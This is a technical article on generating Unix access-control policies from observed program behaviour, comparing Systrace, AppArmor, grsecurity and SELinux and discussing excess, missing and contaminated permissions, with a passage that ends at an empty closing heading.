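# Generating access policies from observed program behaviour

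## Access rules, recording modes and the four learning tools

Policy learning is a computer security technique for writing the rules that confine a program. A tool records the files the program opens, the network connections it makes and the other programs it starts during its ordinary work, then turns that record into a list of permissions. The operating system then blocks anything not on the list. Four tools for Unix-like systems work this way: Systrace, AppArmor's complain mode, grsecurity's learning mode and SELinux's audit2allow utility. Since 2026, research systems have applied the same method to AI agents, using their tool calls (requests to run a function, such as sending an email or reading a file) instead of a program's file accesses.

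An access rule allows a given program to perform a given operation on a given resource. The full set of access rules for one program or system is its policy, called a profile in AppArmor. The training run is the period when the tool watches a program, and the trace is the record of the accesses it made or attempted during that period.

### What ordinary Unix permissions leave open

Access rules serve the principle of least privilege, under which a program or user should hold only the privileges the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975, and its main benefit is that an accident or error does limited damage. They paired it with fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses every access that no rule grants. They argued that a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody soon notices, while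 a mistake in a list of exclusions tends to let through an access that normal use may never reveal. Likewise, when a learned policy lacks a needed rule, something breaks and a user complains, but a rule that should not be there produces no symptom.

Ordinary Unix permissions fall well short of least privilege because they attach to users, not programs. Every file has an owner and a group, and a few bits determine whether the owner, the group and everyone else may read, write or execute it. A program has the rights of the account it runs under. *Fixing Problems*, a chapter in a manual from the Linux vendor Red Hat, describes a web page that the Apache web server cannot read because the page belongs to root, the administrator's account. The remedy is to make the apache account the file's owner.

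That determines what the apache account may do, but it doesn't distinguish the web server serving pages from an intruder who has taken it over through a bug. The intruder can read every file open to apache or to everyone, start most of the programs on the machine and connect to other computers. The intruder can also loosen the permissions on any file that apache owns, because these controls are what Saltzer and Schroeder call "discretionary", meaning that an object's creator may change them. Provos (2003), in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies*, describes the usual next step, which is to become root, for instance by exploiting a flawed "setuid" program, one that runs with its owner's privileges whoever starts it. Root passes nearly all the ordinary permission checks.

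Mandatory access control adds a check that the owner of a file cannot waive. *Grsecurity ACL Documentation V1.5* (Spengler, 2003), the manual by grsecurity's developer, uses the term for a system that restricts access for all users, including root. Red Hat explains that SELinux checks its policy after the ordinary permissions, and only if those allow the access. Such a policy can therefore only take rights away. An intruder inside a confined web server needs both the account's permission and the program's permission for every access, and becoming root bypasses only the account's restrictions. The kernel, the core of the operating system, does the checking, so a kernel bug can still defeat these protections.

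### What a rule looks like

Each tool's notation identifies the program, the operation and the resource. In AppArmor, the line `/var/run/nscd/* r` in Apache's profile lets Apache read the files in `/var/run/nscd`. The SELinux rule `allow certwatch_t var_t:dir write;` lets any process labelled `certwatch_t` write to any directory labelled `var_t`. Systrace rules apply to system calls, which are a program's requests to the kernel. In a name server's policy, the statement `native-bind: sockaddr match "inet-*:53" then permit` lets the server listen on port 53 of any network interface.

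*RBAC Tutorial* (Spengler, 2012) shows how such lines work together in a complete policy for CVS, a server that stores successive versions of source code. (RBAC, role-based access control, is grsecurity's name for its policy system.) The policy hides the file system by default and then reopens parts of it. CVS may read the code repository but may change only one file of tags in it. It may read and add to the history log but not rewrite it, and it may use none of root's special powers. Someone who hijacked this server could copy the code but could not plant a back door in it or erase entries from the log. The slides also point out a weakness in the example. It contains no network rules, so grsecurity allows every connection that Unix would normally allow.

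### Why people wanted the rules written for them

The CVS policy has about two dozen lines, few of which could be guessed from knowing what CVS is for. The server reads the time-zone file, the table of mounted file systems, the list of user accounts, the kernel's report on memory and the kernel's version number. System libraries do much of this reading, so it does not appear in the program's own source code. If an administrator forgets one line, the server fails, sometimes with an obscure message. An administrator who loses patience and grants access to all of `/etc` ends up with a policy that protects much less.

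Provos argues that defining a correct policy requires knowing every code path an uncompromised program may take, and that most programs worth confining are too complicated for this, even when the source code is available. Some policy languages of the time made the task harder because they resembled programming languages. Systrace uses a simple language in which each statement stands on its own, so a tool or a person can extend a policy by appending to it. Provos wanted a policy that permits only the actions a program needs for its intended function.

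Spengler goes further and argues that learned policies are better than written ones. His *Grsecurity ACL Documentation V777* advises using the learning mode because "It can create ACLs better than you can" (an ACL, or access control list, is here a program's set of rules). The 2012 slides explain that a policy shipped with a Linux distribution has to work for every configuration customers might choose, so it permits far more than any single machine needs, whereas a learned policy fits the way one machine uses the software. Spengler offers no measurements and is recommending his own product, but his reasoning seems right. It holds only if the training run resembles later use, and most problems with these tools begin when it doesn't.

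### The learning loop on a web server

All four tools depend on the difference between enforcing mode and recording mode. In enforcing mode the kernel blocks accesses outside the policy and logs them. In recording mode it logs them but lets them happen. Recording mode is called complain mode in AppArmor and permissive mode in SELinux. The log entry, or denial record, looks much the same in both modes. In Red Hat's samples, Apache tries to use a file with the wrong label. Under enforcement the record shows a refused request for the file's status, a step that comes before reading. After an administrator has made Apache's process label permissive, the record shows a successful read. Enforcement is thus a poor way to find out what a program needs, because the first refusal keeps the program from reaching the accesses that would have followed.

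The loop begins with a policy that permits as little as possible, so that nearly everything the program does shows up as a violation. For grsecurity, Spengler gives a starting policy that hides every file, removes every special power, sets the resource limits to zero and disables the network. AppArmor starts with slightly more permissions. *Building profiles from the command line*, from the Linux vendor SUSE, describes profiling Apache by stopping the server and running a program called aa-genprof. The program creates a rough profile with the basic permissions that most programs need, switches it to complain mode and writes a marker into the system log. Only Apache goes into recording mode, and the rest of the machine stays confined. SELinux administrators once had to make the entire machine permissive to do the same job. Red Hat notes that this put the whole system at risk.

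Next the administrator starts Apache and uses as many of its functions as possible, such as serving pages, running scripts and writing logs. The recording time depends on the program. SUSE has one procedure for small programs that finish quickly and another for servers, where recording can continue for weeks and across reboots. On the Gentoo Linux blogs, an administrator who used grsecurity for years on a college's teaching server suggests recording for about a week, or at least long enough to cover one cycle of log rotation and other scheduled jobs. During recording, the server runs without the policy's protection.

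The AppArmor tool then converts the trace into rules. It reads the log from its marker onward and, for each access that the profile does not cover, prompts the administrator to allow it, deny it or write a different rule. Some of the choices permit more than the observed access. If Apache has read `/etc/group`, a list of user groups, the tool offers to allow either that file alone or a bundle of permissions for looking up names of users and computers. SUSE recommends the bundle because it avoids similar prompts later and because a change to the name service then requires an edit in only one place. However, the bundle also gives Apache permissions that nobody saw it use. For other files, the tool proposes a pattern that covers a whole directory.

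After reading through the finished profile, the administrator switches it to enforcing mode, and Apache can now do only what the rules permit. When it attempts anything else, the kernel blocks and logs the attempt. A companion tool, aa-logprof, can turn the log record into a proposed rule, just as aa-genprof did during the training run. Each round should bring fewer questions than the last, but new denials are hard to interpret. Provos observes that an attempt outside the policy might come from a code path that the program had not used before, or from a break-in. Both can produce the same log entry, and a person who has already approved many harmless requests is poorly placed to notice a harmful one.

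Policy learning resembles anomaly detection. Anomaly detection systems, such as those of Forrest and Hofmeyr that Provos discusses, model a program's normal sequences of system calls and treat departures from them as signs of an intrusion, raising alarms. The tools described here instead produce a list of permissions that a person can read and edit and that the kernel can enforce.

### The four tools compared

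| Tool | What it records | What its rules name | Does it prompt a person? | Origin | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systrace | System calls with their arguments | System calls and conditions on their arguments | Not in an automatic training run; in interactive mode, at each call the policy does not cover | 2002 | Discontinued; OpenBSD removed it in 2016 |
| AppArmor complain mode | Accesses outside the profile | Mainly file paths | Yes, for each new access | 1998, under the name SubDomain | Maintained, in the standard Linux kernel |
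| grsecurity learning mode | Accesses the policy would have denied | File paths, special powers, resource limits, network addresses | No; the administrator checks the finished file | Project 2001; learning mode by April 2003 | Maintained, but kernel patches go only to customers |
| SELinux with audit2allow | Denial records | Labels of processes and resources | Not rule by rule; the administrator decides whether to load the result | SELinux released in 2000 | Maintained, in the standard Linux kernel |

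Systrace also differs from the other tools in that users start programs under it themselves and may keep their own policies, so by default it confines only programs someone has chosen to confine. The OpenBSD project, which adopted Systrace for its Unix-like operating system, later conceded in a slide that it had failed to make using Systrace mandatory. In the same slide, the project described Systrace as hard to use intelligently and listed one success, a sandbox around the part of the OpenSSH remote-login server that handles connections before the user logs in. That sandbox lasted about ten years.

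Grsecurity is still under active development, but the public can no longer download its current version. *Passing the Baton* (Spengler and The PaX Team, 2017) announced that the version for Linux 4.9 would be the last released to non-subscribers. In January 2026 grsecurity's *Download* page listed its kernel patches under "Customer-Only Downloads", and grsecurity's *6.18 Chosen as Next Stable Tree* shows patches updated on 7 August 2026. The learning mode needs one of these patched kernels because the kernel writes the learning log. Gradm, the separate program that turns the log into rules, was at a version from November 2021. Anyone who wants to try policy learning on a current Linux system without paying will therefore most likely use AppArmor or SELinux.

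## Observed, needed and permitted accesses

Provos defines a good policy as one that allows "only those actions necessary for the intended functionality of the application" and denies everything else. A learning tool has no record of which actions are necessary, only of which ones the program performed. To say how far a learned policy falls short, one has to keep four sets of accesses apart:

- The observed set, *O*, contains every access in the trace.
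- The needed set, *N*, contains the accesses without which the program fails at some part of its intended job.
- The authorised set, *A*, contains the accesses that the machine's owner would approve if someone explained them.
- The permitted set, *P*, contains the accesses that the learned policy allows.

A policy is good in Provos's sense when *P* equals *N*. A tool that copied the trace line by line would make *P* equal to *O*, so it would produce a good policy only if the training run made every access the program needs and no others. Provos assumes that during training the program contains no malicious code and handles only benign data. This places *O* inside *A* but not necessarily inside *N*, because an owner may not object to an access that the program doesn't need. A training run that meets the assumption can therefore still produce an over-broad policy.

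*N* and *A* can also differ. A program may need to send usage data to its maker for one feature to work, but the owner may not want that feature. A trace can't show whether to permit the access, so a person has to decide.

### Three errors and their rates

The set difference *P* − *N* contains the accesses that the policy permits but the program does not need. An intruder can use them without having to bypass the policy. Some come from unneeded accesses in the trace, and others from generalisation, when a rule covers a whole directory or every file with a certain label. *N* − *P* contains the accesses that the program needs but the policy blocks, usually because training never reached the code that makes them. *O* − *A* contains recorded accesses that the owner would never have authorised, such as those of an intruder who was active during training.

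Suppose a web server needs 40 accesses, all of which its owner would authorise. The training run records 50: 32 that the server needs, 15 harmless ones that it doesn't, and 3 made by an intruder. Coverage is 32 out of 40, or 80%. One tool copies the trace, while another replaces some entries with directory patterns, which add 50 more accesses, 4 of them needed.

| | Policy copies the trace | Policy uses directory patterns |
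|---|---|---|
| Accesses permitted | 50 | 100 |
| Needed accesses among them | 32 | 36 |
| Excess rate: share of *P* outside *N* | 18 of 50 = 36% | 64 of 100 = 64% |
| Missing rate: share of *N* outside *P* | 8 of 40 = 20% | 4 of 40 = 10% |
| Contamination rate: share of *O* outside *A* | 3 of 50 = 6% | 3 of 50 = 6% |

The patterns halve the missing rate and nearly double the excess rate. The contamination rate stays the same because it describes the training run, but both policies permanently permit the intruder's three accesses. The rates also count all accesses equally, so reading the time-zone file counts as much as reading the password file.

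Research on system-call filters uses similar measures under other names. *B-Side* (2024), which presents a tool that lists a program's system calls by analysing its compiled code, counts missing calls as false negatives and unneeded ones as false positives.

### Accesses a program uses but does not need

*N* is hard to measure because no log contains it. The direct method is to remove accesses and see what breaks. *Loupe* (Lefeuvre, Gain and colleagues, 2023) does this for compatibility rather than security, to show developers of a new operating system which Linux system calls must work before existing programs will run on it. The tool runs a program under a test script and records its system calls. It then repeats the test twice for each call, once returning a "not implemented" error instead of performing the call (stubbing) and once reporting success without doing anything (faking). If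 the program passes either test, it does not require that call. A last run applies all the substitutions together, since a program might survive each one alone but not all at once.

Loupe could stub or fake, on average, 46% of the system calls it traced while seven popular server programs ran their own test suites. Among the seven, the share ranged from 31% for the web server Nginx to 58% for Lighttpd, also a web server. With standard benchmarks, which exercise fewer functions, the average was 60%. The database Redis made 68 different calls during its test suite and required 42 of them. By that measure, a policy copied from the Redis trace would have an excess rate of 38% before any generalisation.

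Programs tolerate failed calls for several reasons:

- Redis asks the kernel for the machine's memory size only to write it in a debugging log, and ignores a failure.
- If Redis cannot find out the width of the terminal, it assumes 80 characters.
- The C library tries to contact a cache of user and host names on behalf of many programs, and carries on without it if the connection fails. (The line for `/var/run/nscd` in Apache's profile concerns the same cache.)

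According to Red Hat, programs and libraries often probe for more access than they require, so the standard SELinux policy has "dontaudit" rules, which refuse an access without logging it. The file manager Nautilus checks whether it may read, write or execute each file so that it can display the file correctly. According to the description of a change to the Linux kernel's SELinux code, these checks produced masses of denial records, as if Nautilus had tried to write to the files. Ordinary dontaudit rules would have silenced the records but also hidden real attacks, so the kernel gained a separate permission for such checks. Nautilus can display a file correctly without write access to it, but a rule written from the denial record would grant that access.

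The 46% overstates what an access policy could safely remove, because it includes calls that a program can do without only if Loupe fakes their success, whereas AppArmor and SELinux return an error. For example, Nginx exits if a call to preserve its privileges during a change of user fails, but runs if Loupe fakes success, so it needs that call under an AppArmor or SELinux policy. A program may also behave differently depending on whether the error means that a file is forbidden or that it does not exist, so Provos lets a Systrace policy specify the error code.

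What counts as needed also depends on the test script. Loupe could fake the `write` call in Nginx because the script did not check the access log. Nginx stopped writing that log and ran 15% faster as a result, but an administrator investigating a break-in would want it. Faking another call left the main functions of Redis intact but broke persistence, the feature that saves its data to disk. Lefeuvre and colleagues also list `setgroups`, which changes a process's group memberships, as a call that Loupe can fake, since it has no meaning on the single-program systems they have in mind. On an ordinary server, a program that received a false success from `setgroups` could keep rights it was meant to give up and still pass every test.

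A policy can also contain unneeded entries because recording started too early. Researchers often build system-call filters with the tracing program strace, which begins recording before the traced program has loaded. *SysComb* (2026) shows that the trace therefore includes calls that load and initialise the program but that its own logic never requires. SysComb starts recording at the program's entry point, and the programs it filtered all completed their test suites without errors. A filter that takes effect after loading can be smaller because it can omit calls the program needs only while loading.

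All these figures count whole system calls, because Linux has a few hundred of them, while a file pattern also covers files that nobody has created yet. But Lefeuvre and colleagues found that many programs require `prlimit64`, which reads and sets resource limits, and use only 3 of its 16 features. A rule that permits the call by name permits all 16, so a count of whole calls does not include this excess.

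### How recording mode changes the trace

Because recording mode lets accesses outside the policy go ahead, the program, or the kernel acting for it, never has to try another way.

The Linux kernel used to provide a clear example. Linux divides root's power into pieces called capabilities. One of them, CAP_DAC_READ_SEARCH, allows a process to read files regardless of their permission bits. Another, CAP_DAC_OVERRIDE, allows it to write to them as well. When a process running as root tried to read a file that the permission bits did not allow it to read, the kernel checked for the broader capability first. In enforcing mode, if that check failed, the kernel checked for the narrower capability, which was enough. In recording mode, the first check succeeded, so the kernel never made the second. The trace then contained the broader capability, which the process did not need, and omitted the narrower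 one, which it did. If an administrator deleted the broad rule, the program would break until someone added the narrow one. The kernel patch *fs* (Smalley, 2017) reversed the order of the checks because the old order produced misleading log entries.

Programs follow the same pattern in their own code. Services that run under systemd, which starts and supervises services on most Linux systems, report their status through a function that tries to enlarge a network buffer. Linux has an ordinary option for this, which is subject to a size limit, and a privileged one that ignores the limit. The privileged option requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, a capability that also covers much of the machine's network configuration. In a version of systemd packaged by CentOS, the code tried the privileged option first and used the ordinary one if that failed. A training run of a service with root's powers would therefore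 record CAP_NET_ADMIN, even though the service would still work under a policy without it.

Bui, in *socket-util*, later reversed the order in systemd, so that it tried the ordinary option before the privileged one. Under the old order, services without the capability filled AppArmor's logs with denials even when the size they requested was within the limit, and administrators could mistake those denials for a break-in. However, the ordinary option reports success even when the kernel has set a smaller buffer than requested. Watanabe, in *util*, added a check of the resulting size, so that the code tries the privileged option only if the buffer is still too small.

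Experts disagreed about whether services need the larger buffer. Coker (2017), in *dontaudit net_admin for SO_SNDBUFFORCE*, proposed that SELinux should silently refuse the capability to the remote-login server sshd, the anonymity service Tor and the rpcbind service, since the ordinary option gives the same result with a possibly smaller buffer. In a parallel discussion, *net_admin audit for setsockopt SO_SNDBUFFORCE* (Göttsche, 2017), Smalley warned that refusing the capability risked silent breakage. Coker answered that all three had run without it for some time with no apparent breakage. Smalley replied that the breakage might be subtle, since the programs presumably use the privileged option for a reason, and refusing it might slow them down or make them easier to overload. The maintainer of the SELinux reference policy merged Coker's patch. Coker's experience is decent evidence that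 the services do their jobs without the capability, although neither he nor Smalley offered performance measurements. Coker accepted Smalley's other objection, that silent refusals would hide the cause if a later version of these programs needed the capability for something else.

Android's network service shows that the permissions a program needs can depend on how its code is written rather than on what it is meant to do. In *Try using SO_RCVBUF if SO_RCVBUFFORCE fails*, Chavez describes the service running without CAP_NET_ADMIN in a container, a packaged environment that shares the host's kernel. The service tried only SO_RCVBUFFORCE, which requires that capability, and failed, even though the system's limit was high enough for the unprivileged SO_RCVBUF to work. After Chavez added SO_RCVBUF as a fallback, the service no longer needed the capability, and its intended functionality was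 unchanged.

When a program can get the same result in two ways, neither is strictly necessary, but the policy must permit one of them. More than one policy then fits Provos's definition, and the better policy permits the method that is less useful to an intruder. Recording mode tends to produce a policy that permits the other method, because programmers often try the more powerful one first.

A trace can also be incomplete because of how it was recorded. Spector (2015), in *Switching to enforcing mode introduces new policy issues?*, reported that an SELinux policy with no denials in permissive mode produced new ones under enforcement. Smalley suggested that a refusal can make the kernel or a program take a different path, with checks that permissive mode never triggers, and had seen this happen before. That probably doesn't explain Spector's case, because most of the new denials were for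 searching directories. A program can't open a file without searching its directory, so permissive mode should have logged those denials too. Smalley came to suspect that the logging system was losing records. Another developer, Paul Moore, pointed out that permissive mode logs a given denial only once until someone resets SELinux's cache of decisions.

Loupe's method finds unneeded entries by removing a rule, enforcing the rest and running the tests again. The usual learning loop adds a rule when something breaks but never removes one to test whether anything breaks without it.

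### What a policy equal to the needed set still allows

Provos acknowledges that even when *P* equals *N*, an intruder may still abuse the program's "innate functionality". A name server has to listen for queries on port 53 and answer them, so an intruder who controls it can send false answers using only accesses the policy permits. The hijacked CVS server can copy the source code because its function is to serve source code. A system-call policy also can't take account of what happens inside the program. Provos gives the example of a login service, which should gain extra privileges only after a user authenticates. The policy can forbid root logins altogether, but it can't make a permission depend on whether the password was right.

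The calls that Loupe could almost never remove are also useful to an intruder. They start programs, open network connections, send data over them and allocate memory.

In *BEACON*, Kang, Marin and colleagues (2025) ran 71 container images under varied workloads, generated policies from the system calls and capabilities they observed, and checked whether each policy blocked what known kernel flaws require. Exploiting such a flaw can let an intruder escape from the container. None of the policies permitted `waitid`, so all 71 containers were protected from a flaw reached through it. Several other flaws require raw network sockets, for which a process needs a capability called CAP_NET_RAW. Many containers need ordinary sockets, but the policies still blocked these flaws in 70 of 71 containers by withholding the capability. They protected no container from a flaw reached through `write`, since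 every container writes data.

The Dirty COW flaw falls between these extremes. Its published exploit uses `madvise`, which programs call to give the kernel hints about their use of memory. Kang and colleagues' policies excluded the call in 22 containers that never made it, and could exclude it in 6 more that made it only in some environments. The policies permitted it in the rest because Kang and colleagues treat every observed call as needed. Their functionality score is the share of tested environments in which the policy permits every observed call and capability, so refusing `madvise` lowers the score even if the program would have ignored the refusal. Lefeuvre and colleagues found no measurable change in Redis's performance or resource use when Loupe stubbed or faked its memory hints. Many of the remaining containers could therefore probably lose `madvise` without harm, whereas a database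 would fail any test without `write`.

Provos relies on an audit trail to address abuse of accesses the program needs. A Systrace rule can permit a call and log it, which gives an investigator evidence but does not stop the intruder.

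## How Systrace turned system calls into rules

Systrace is the easiest of the four tools to follow from recorded behaviour to rule, because its automatic mode copies the file names and network addresses a program uses into the policy unchanged. Niels Provos wrote it at the University of Michigan, and NetBSD added it to its Unix-like operating system in 2002, after OpenBSD had done the same. Systrace uses system-call interposition, meaning it stops a program's system calls on their way into the kernel and decides which may proceed. Provos chose this point because a program can make lasting changes to a machine only through system calls.

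### A table in the kernel and a daemon outside it

A monitor of this kind can run as an ordinary process or inside the kernel. An ordinary process is easier to move between operating systems, but it is slow and may lose track of the programs it watches as they start and exit. A monitor inside the kernel is fast but makes the kernel more complicated. Provos put a small part in the kernel and the rest in a daemon (a background process).

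The kernel part keeps a table for each policy, with one entry per system call. According to OpenBSD's *SYSTRACE(4)* manual page, each entry is set to permit the call, refuse it or ask the daemon. Every entry in a new table starts as "ask". If the entry is "permit" or "refuse", the kernel acts at once, without checking the call's arguments, such as the name of the file to open. If it is "ask", the kernel puts the program to sleep, sends the daemon a message and waits for a decision.

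Provos designed this exchange so that a failure would not free a confined program from its restrictions. Each message has a number that the daemon's answer must repeat, so an answer about one call can't be applied to another. If a signal wakes the program before the answer arrives, the kernel refuses the call. If the daemon dies, the kernel kills every program the daemon was monitoring.

Asking the daemon is slow. Provos timed two system calls on a 1.14 GHz Pentium III running OpenBSD: `open`, which opens a file, and `geteuid`, which returns the ID of the user whose rights a program has. `geteuid` does almost no work, so nearly all of any extra time it takes is Systrace's overhead.

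| Who decides | `geteuid` (microseconds) | `open` (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (no Systrace) | 0.35 | 5.52 |
| Kernel table | 0.46 | 5.88 |
| Daemon | 37.71 | 139.20 for a path with one component, 231.12 for four |

The kernel table adds about a tenth of a microsecond to `geteuid`. The daemon makes the call more than 100 times slower, mostly because the processor has to switch to the daemon and back. For `open`, the daemon also has to work out which file the path refers to, which adds about 30 microseconds per path component.

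This overhead limits what a policy can examine. Programs call `read` and `write` so often that Systrace usually permits both in the kernel table, without looking at the arguments, and controls access to a file when the program opens it. The total slowdown then depends on how often a program needs the daemon. Provos found no significant slowdown when the compression program gzip ran under Systrace, since it spends its time computing. A benchmark that unpacked and compiled Systrace's own source code took 31% longer, 13.71 seconds instead of 10.44. It made about 137,000 system calls on its own and about 726,000 under Systrace, because on OpenBSD the daemon needed many further calls to find the current directory. Sending all of the original 137,000 calls to the daemon, each with the same added delay as a `geteuid`, would have added about five seconds even without the work on file names.

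### Translating and grouping the calls

The kernel receives a system call as a number with a few arguments, many of them codes or memory addresses. The daemon translates these into readable text that a rule can test. When the network utility ping asks for a raw socket, the daemon turns the call into `socket: sockdom: AF_INET, socktype: SOCK_RAW`. The translation omits the call's third argument because it made no difference on the systems Provos supported.

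A program can name a file relative to its current directory, and a symbolic link can make one name lead to a different file. The daemon therefore resolves each file name to a full path without links and checks that path against the rules. The kernel then uses the resolved path instead of the original, which was Provos's defence against a program that changes its arguments between the check and the call.

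The daemon also groups similar calls. Programs can get information about a file through `access`, `stat` or `lstat`. Systrace treats these calls and `open` for reading as one virtual call named `fsread`. Calls that change the file system, including `open` for writing, become `fswrite`. Grouping shortens policies and reduces the number of questions during training, but it also permits more than the trace contains. For example, a program that only checked whether a file existed gets a rule that lets it read the file. An option turns the grouping off.

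### Conditions and actions

A Systrace rule has a condition, which compares a translated argument with some text, and an action, which permits the call, denies it or asks the user. OpenBSD's manual page *SYSTRACE(1)* lists operators including `eq` for an exact match, `match` for a file pattern with wildcards, `sub` for a substring and `re` for a regular expression. A rule can join conditions with "and", "or" and "not".

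The first three statements below come from the policy Provos published for the name server, and the last comes from the manual's sample policy for `ls`, the command that lists files. The prefix `native` marks calls in the operating system's own format, since Systrace could also confine programs built for another system.

| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| `native-accept: permit` | The server may accept any incoming connection; the kernel table decides |
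| `native-chroot: filename eq "/var/named" then permit` | The server may shut itself into the directory `/var/named` |
| `native-connect: sockaddr eq "/dev/log" then permit` | The server may connect to the system's logging service |
| `native-fsread: filename eq "/etc" then deny[eperm], if group != wheel` | `ls` may not read `/etc` for anyone outside the administrators' group, and gets the error "operation not permitted" |

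The daemon reads the rules for a call in order and stops at the first one whose condition is true. A new rule goes at the end, so it affects only calls that no earlier rule covers and can't override an earlier refusal. If no rule applies, Systrace prompts the user or, under automatic enforcement, denies the call and logs it.

A permit rule can also grant a privilege. If it ends in `as root`, the kernel performs that one call with root's rights and then takes them away. Ping, for example, needs root's rights to create its raw socket. With such a rule it can start without special rights, so an intruder who took it over would gain very little. The daemon has to run as root for this to work, because otherwise any user could write a policy that granted root's rights.

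Systrace's code did not always follow its documentation. The manual describes `eq` as an exact match, but the comparison in *filter.c*, the source file that evaluates the rules, ignores case (Provos, 2002). Unix treats `Notes` and `notes` as different files, so a rule permitting one also permitted the other. This probably mattered little in practice, but nobody reading the policy would have noticed it.

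### Automatic generation

In automatic mode, Systrace lets the program do whatever it attempts. It checks each call against the policy so far and, if no rule covers the call, appends one that does. According to the source code, the daemon writes an `eq` test for each argument it can translate and joins the tests with "and". If there are no translated arguments, the rule is a bare `permit`. Ferguson (2003) published a policy for a program called sidecar with rules of this form, such as `linux-socket: sockdom eq "AF_INET" and socktype eq "SOCK_STREAM" then permit`, which lets the program create sockets for ordinary internet connections.

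InformIT's *systrace in OpenBSD*, a book chapter, gives a small example. A user called jose runs `systrace -A ls` in the home directory. The resulting policy has 19 statements, and only two of them have a condition. One permits reading `/home/jose`, and the other permits reading a settings file for the memory allocator. The other 17 unconditionally permit calls that manage memory, handle files that are already open, write output or exit. When jose later runs `ls /etc/` under this policy, the command fails with "Operation not permitted" because the training run did not list `/etc`.

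The policy for `ls` restricts file names tightly but everything else loosely. For example, programs use `ioctl` to send commands to all kinds of devices. `ls` used it for one purpose, but Systrace did not record which, so the policy permits any use of the call. Even a tool that copies the trace therefore generalises wherever its translators leave out details.

A training run can produce more than one policy because Systrace, by default, gives each new program its own. In O'Reilly's *Automated Systrace Policy Creation*, Michael Lucas trains Systrace on inetd, a program that waits for network connections and starts the service each one needs. He connects to its time services and opens a chat client that triggers a request for a user's identity. This produces two policy files, one for inetd, which answers time requests itself, and one for identd, which inetd starts to handle identity requests.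 Lucas advises reading the generated policies, looking up each call and tightening the rules where possible.

Exact copying fails when a program chooses names at random. Many programs create temporary files through the function `mkstemp`, which replaces the six X's in a name such as `/tmp/confXXXXXX` with random characters. Provos gives an example in which the program gets `/tmp/confJ31A69`, so Systrace appends this rule:

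`fswrite: filename eq "/tmp/confJ31A69" then permit`

The next run will use another name, and the rule will never apply again. Provos therefore edits the policy after training so that the rule tests for a pattern:

`fswrite: filename match "/tmp/conf*" then permit`

Systrace couldn't have produced the pattern `/tmp/conf*` by itself from one run, because nothing in the recorded name shows that `J31A69` is random and `conf` is fixed. Either someone has to know how the program works or a tool has to compare several runs. The pattern also permits more than the program needs, because it matches every name in `/tmp` that begins with "conf", including other programs' files. In the source code, `match` also accepts anything below a directory whose name fits, so the rule would allow writing to `/tmp/config/keys`. Replacing the asterisk with six question marks would have limited the match to names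 of the right length.

Provos used a simple script to make such changes for the compilation benchmark, which involved 44 programs. People also edited learned rules by hand to make them work for other users. For example, InformIT reproduces rules for the chat program Gaim in which someone had put the variable `$HOME` in the path to match any user's home directory.

### Interactive generation

For programs that may be malicious, or whose code paths a training run can't cover, Systrace can ask the user instead. The program starts with little or no policy, and Systrace prompts the user, in a window or on the terminal, about each call the policy doesn't cover. The prompt shows the program's path, its process number, the policy in use and its number of rules, and the system call with its translated arguments. In InformIT's example, the network monitor tcpdump tries to call `issetugid`, about which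 most administrators would have no opinion. The program waits until the user answers, so Lucas advises deciding quickly.

The user has several possible answers:

- `permit` and `deny` settle the matter for the future as well, and `deny` can specify an error code.
- `permit-now` and `deny-now` apply only to the present call.
- `kill` ends the program, and `detach` ends its supervision.
- `review` lists the existing rules, and `template` inserts a set of ready-made ones.
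- The user can also type a complete rule. If it doesn't cover the call in question, Systrace discards it and asks again.

Short answers to Systrace's prompts produce broader rules than automatic training does. When a mail program tries to connect to one server, automatic mode writes a rule for that server's address. In the November 2003 source code, a user who types `permit` instead gets the rule `native-connect: permit`, which allows connections to every address. If the program asks to read one file, `permit` lets it read any file the user can read. To avoid the broad rule, the user has to type the narrow one in full or answer `permit-now` and face the question again next time. Users who have already answered dozens of prompts are unlikely to do either.

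According to a description on the Linux site Pro-Linux, Systrace at first prompts the user about every system call, but after a few minutes the program runs without prompts, and a later warning normally indicates a security problem. A warning can also reveal an ordinary bug. Provos (2002) reports in *external policy enforcement*, a message to the Bugtraq security mailing list, that Systrace caught Gaim trying to change the permissions of a file whose name was the text of his contact list. Gaim had used the list's contents in place of its file name. If Provos had added a contact during an automatic training run, Systrace would have written a rule permitting the mistake.

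### The argument over how fast policies settle

NetBSD's security mailing list discussed Systrace on 31 May 2002, shortly before Provos announced it on Bugtraq. In *Re: oooh! neat new toy!!!*, Steven Bellovin (2002), a security researcher at AT&T, doubted that people could produce good policies easily. He expected many false alarms because programs behave differently after small changes in their surroundings. For example, a mail program may use the second server on its list only when the first is down, and the steps for looking up a computer's name depend on the state of the network's name servers and on what they have recently stored. He accepted that Systrace's rules could express all this but thought that getting them right would take "a lot more work than you think".

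Provos (2002) thought Bellovin too sceptical. He replied that policy generation "converges very fast" to a policy that covers a program's normal behaviour, and that creating a completely new policy takes a few minutes. He ran all the third-party software on his own desktop under Systrace, including the web browser Opera.

Dug Song helped run Systrace at monkey.org, a provider of Unix accounts in Ann Arbor. Song (2002) answered the example with a single rule, `native-connect: sockaddr match "*:25" then permit`, which allows connections to port 25, the mail port, on any computer. Song also reported that system-call behaviour is surprisingly regular and that only a few calls need checking, such as those that start programs, open files or make connections. Song considered many others "fine to otherwise include by default".

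Song's rule solves the problem of the second mail server and takes seconds to write, but only because Song knew what port 25 is for and accepted a broader rule. A trace would have shown only the address of the server that happened to be up. The broader rule would let an intruder who controlled the mail program send the user's files to any mail server on the internet.

Provos's reply doesn't answer Bellovin's objection either. The questions stop once the policy covers what the user has been doing with the program, which for a mail program may well take only a few minutes. Bellovin was asking about events that don't occur in those minutes, such as a server failure. The absence of questions is good evidence that the policy fits normal use, but weak evidence about anything else. Neither side counted how many questions appeared over weeks of use, which would have helped settle the dispute.

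Metzger (2002), a NetBSD developer, accepted Bellovin's point but wanted Systrace for another purpose. An administrator could use it to stop a server from starting other programs or accessing any files except its two configuration files and its log. The administrator writes such a policy from their own requirements, without a training run. This is probably the better method for servers as simple as Metzger's example, but it is less useful for programs like Opera, because nobody can list from memory everything they need.

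### The deployment at monkey.org

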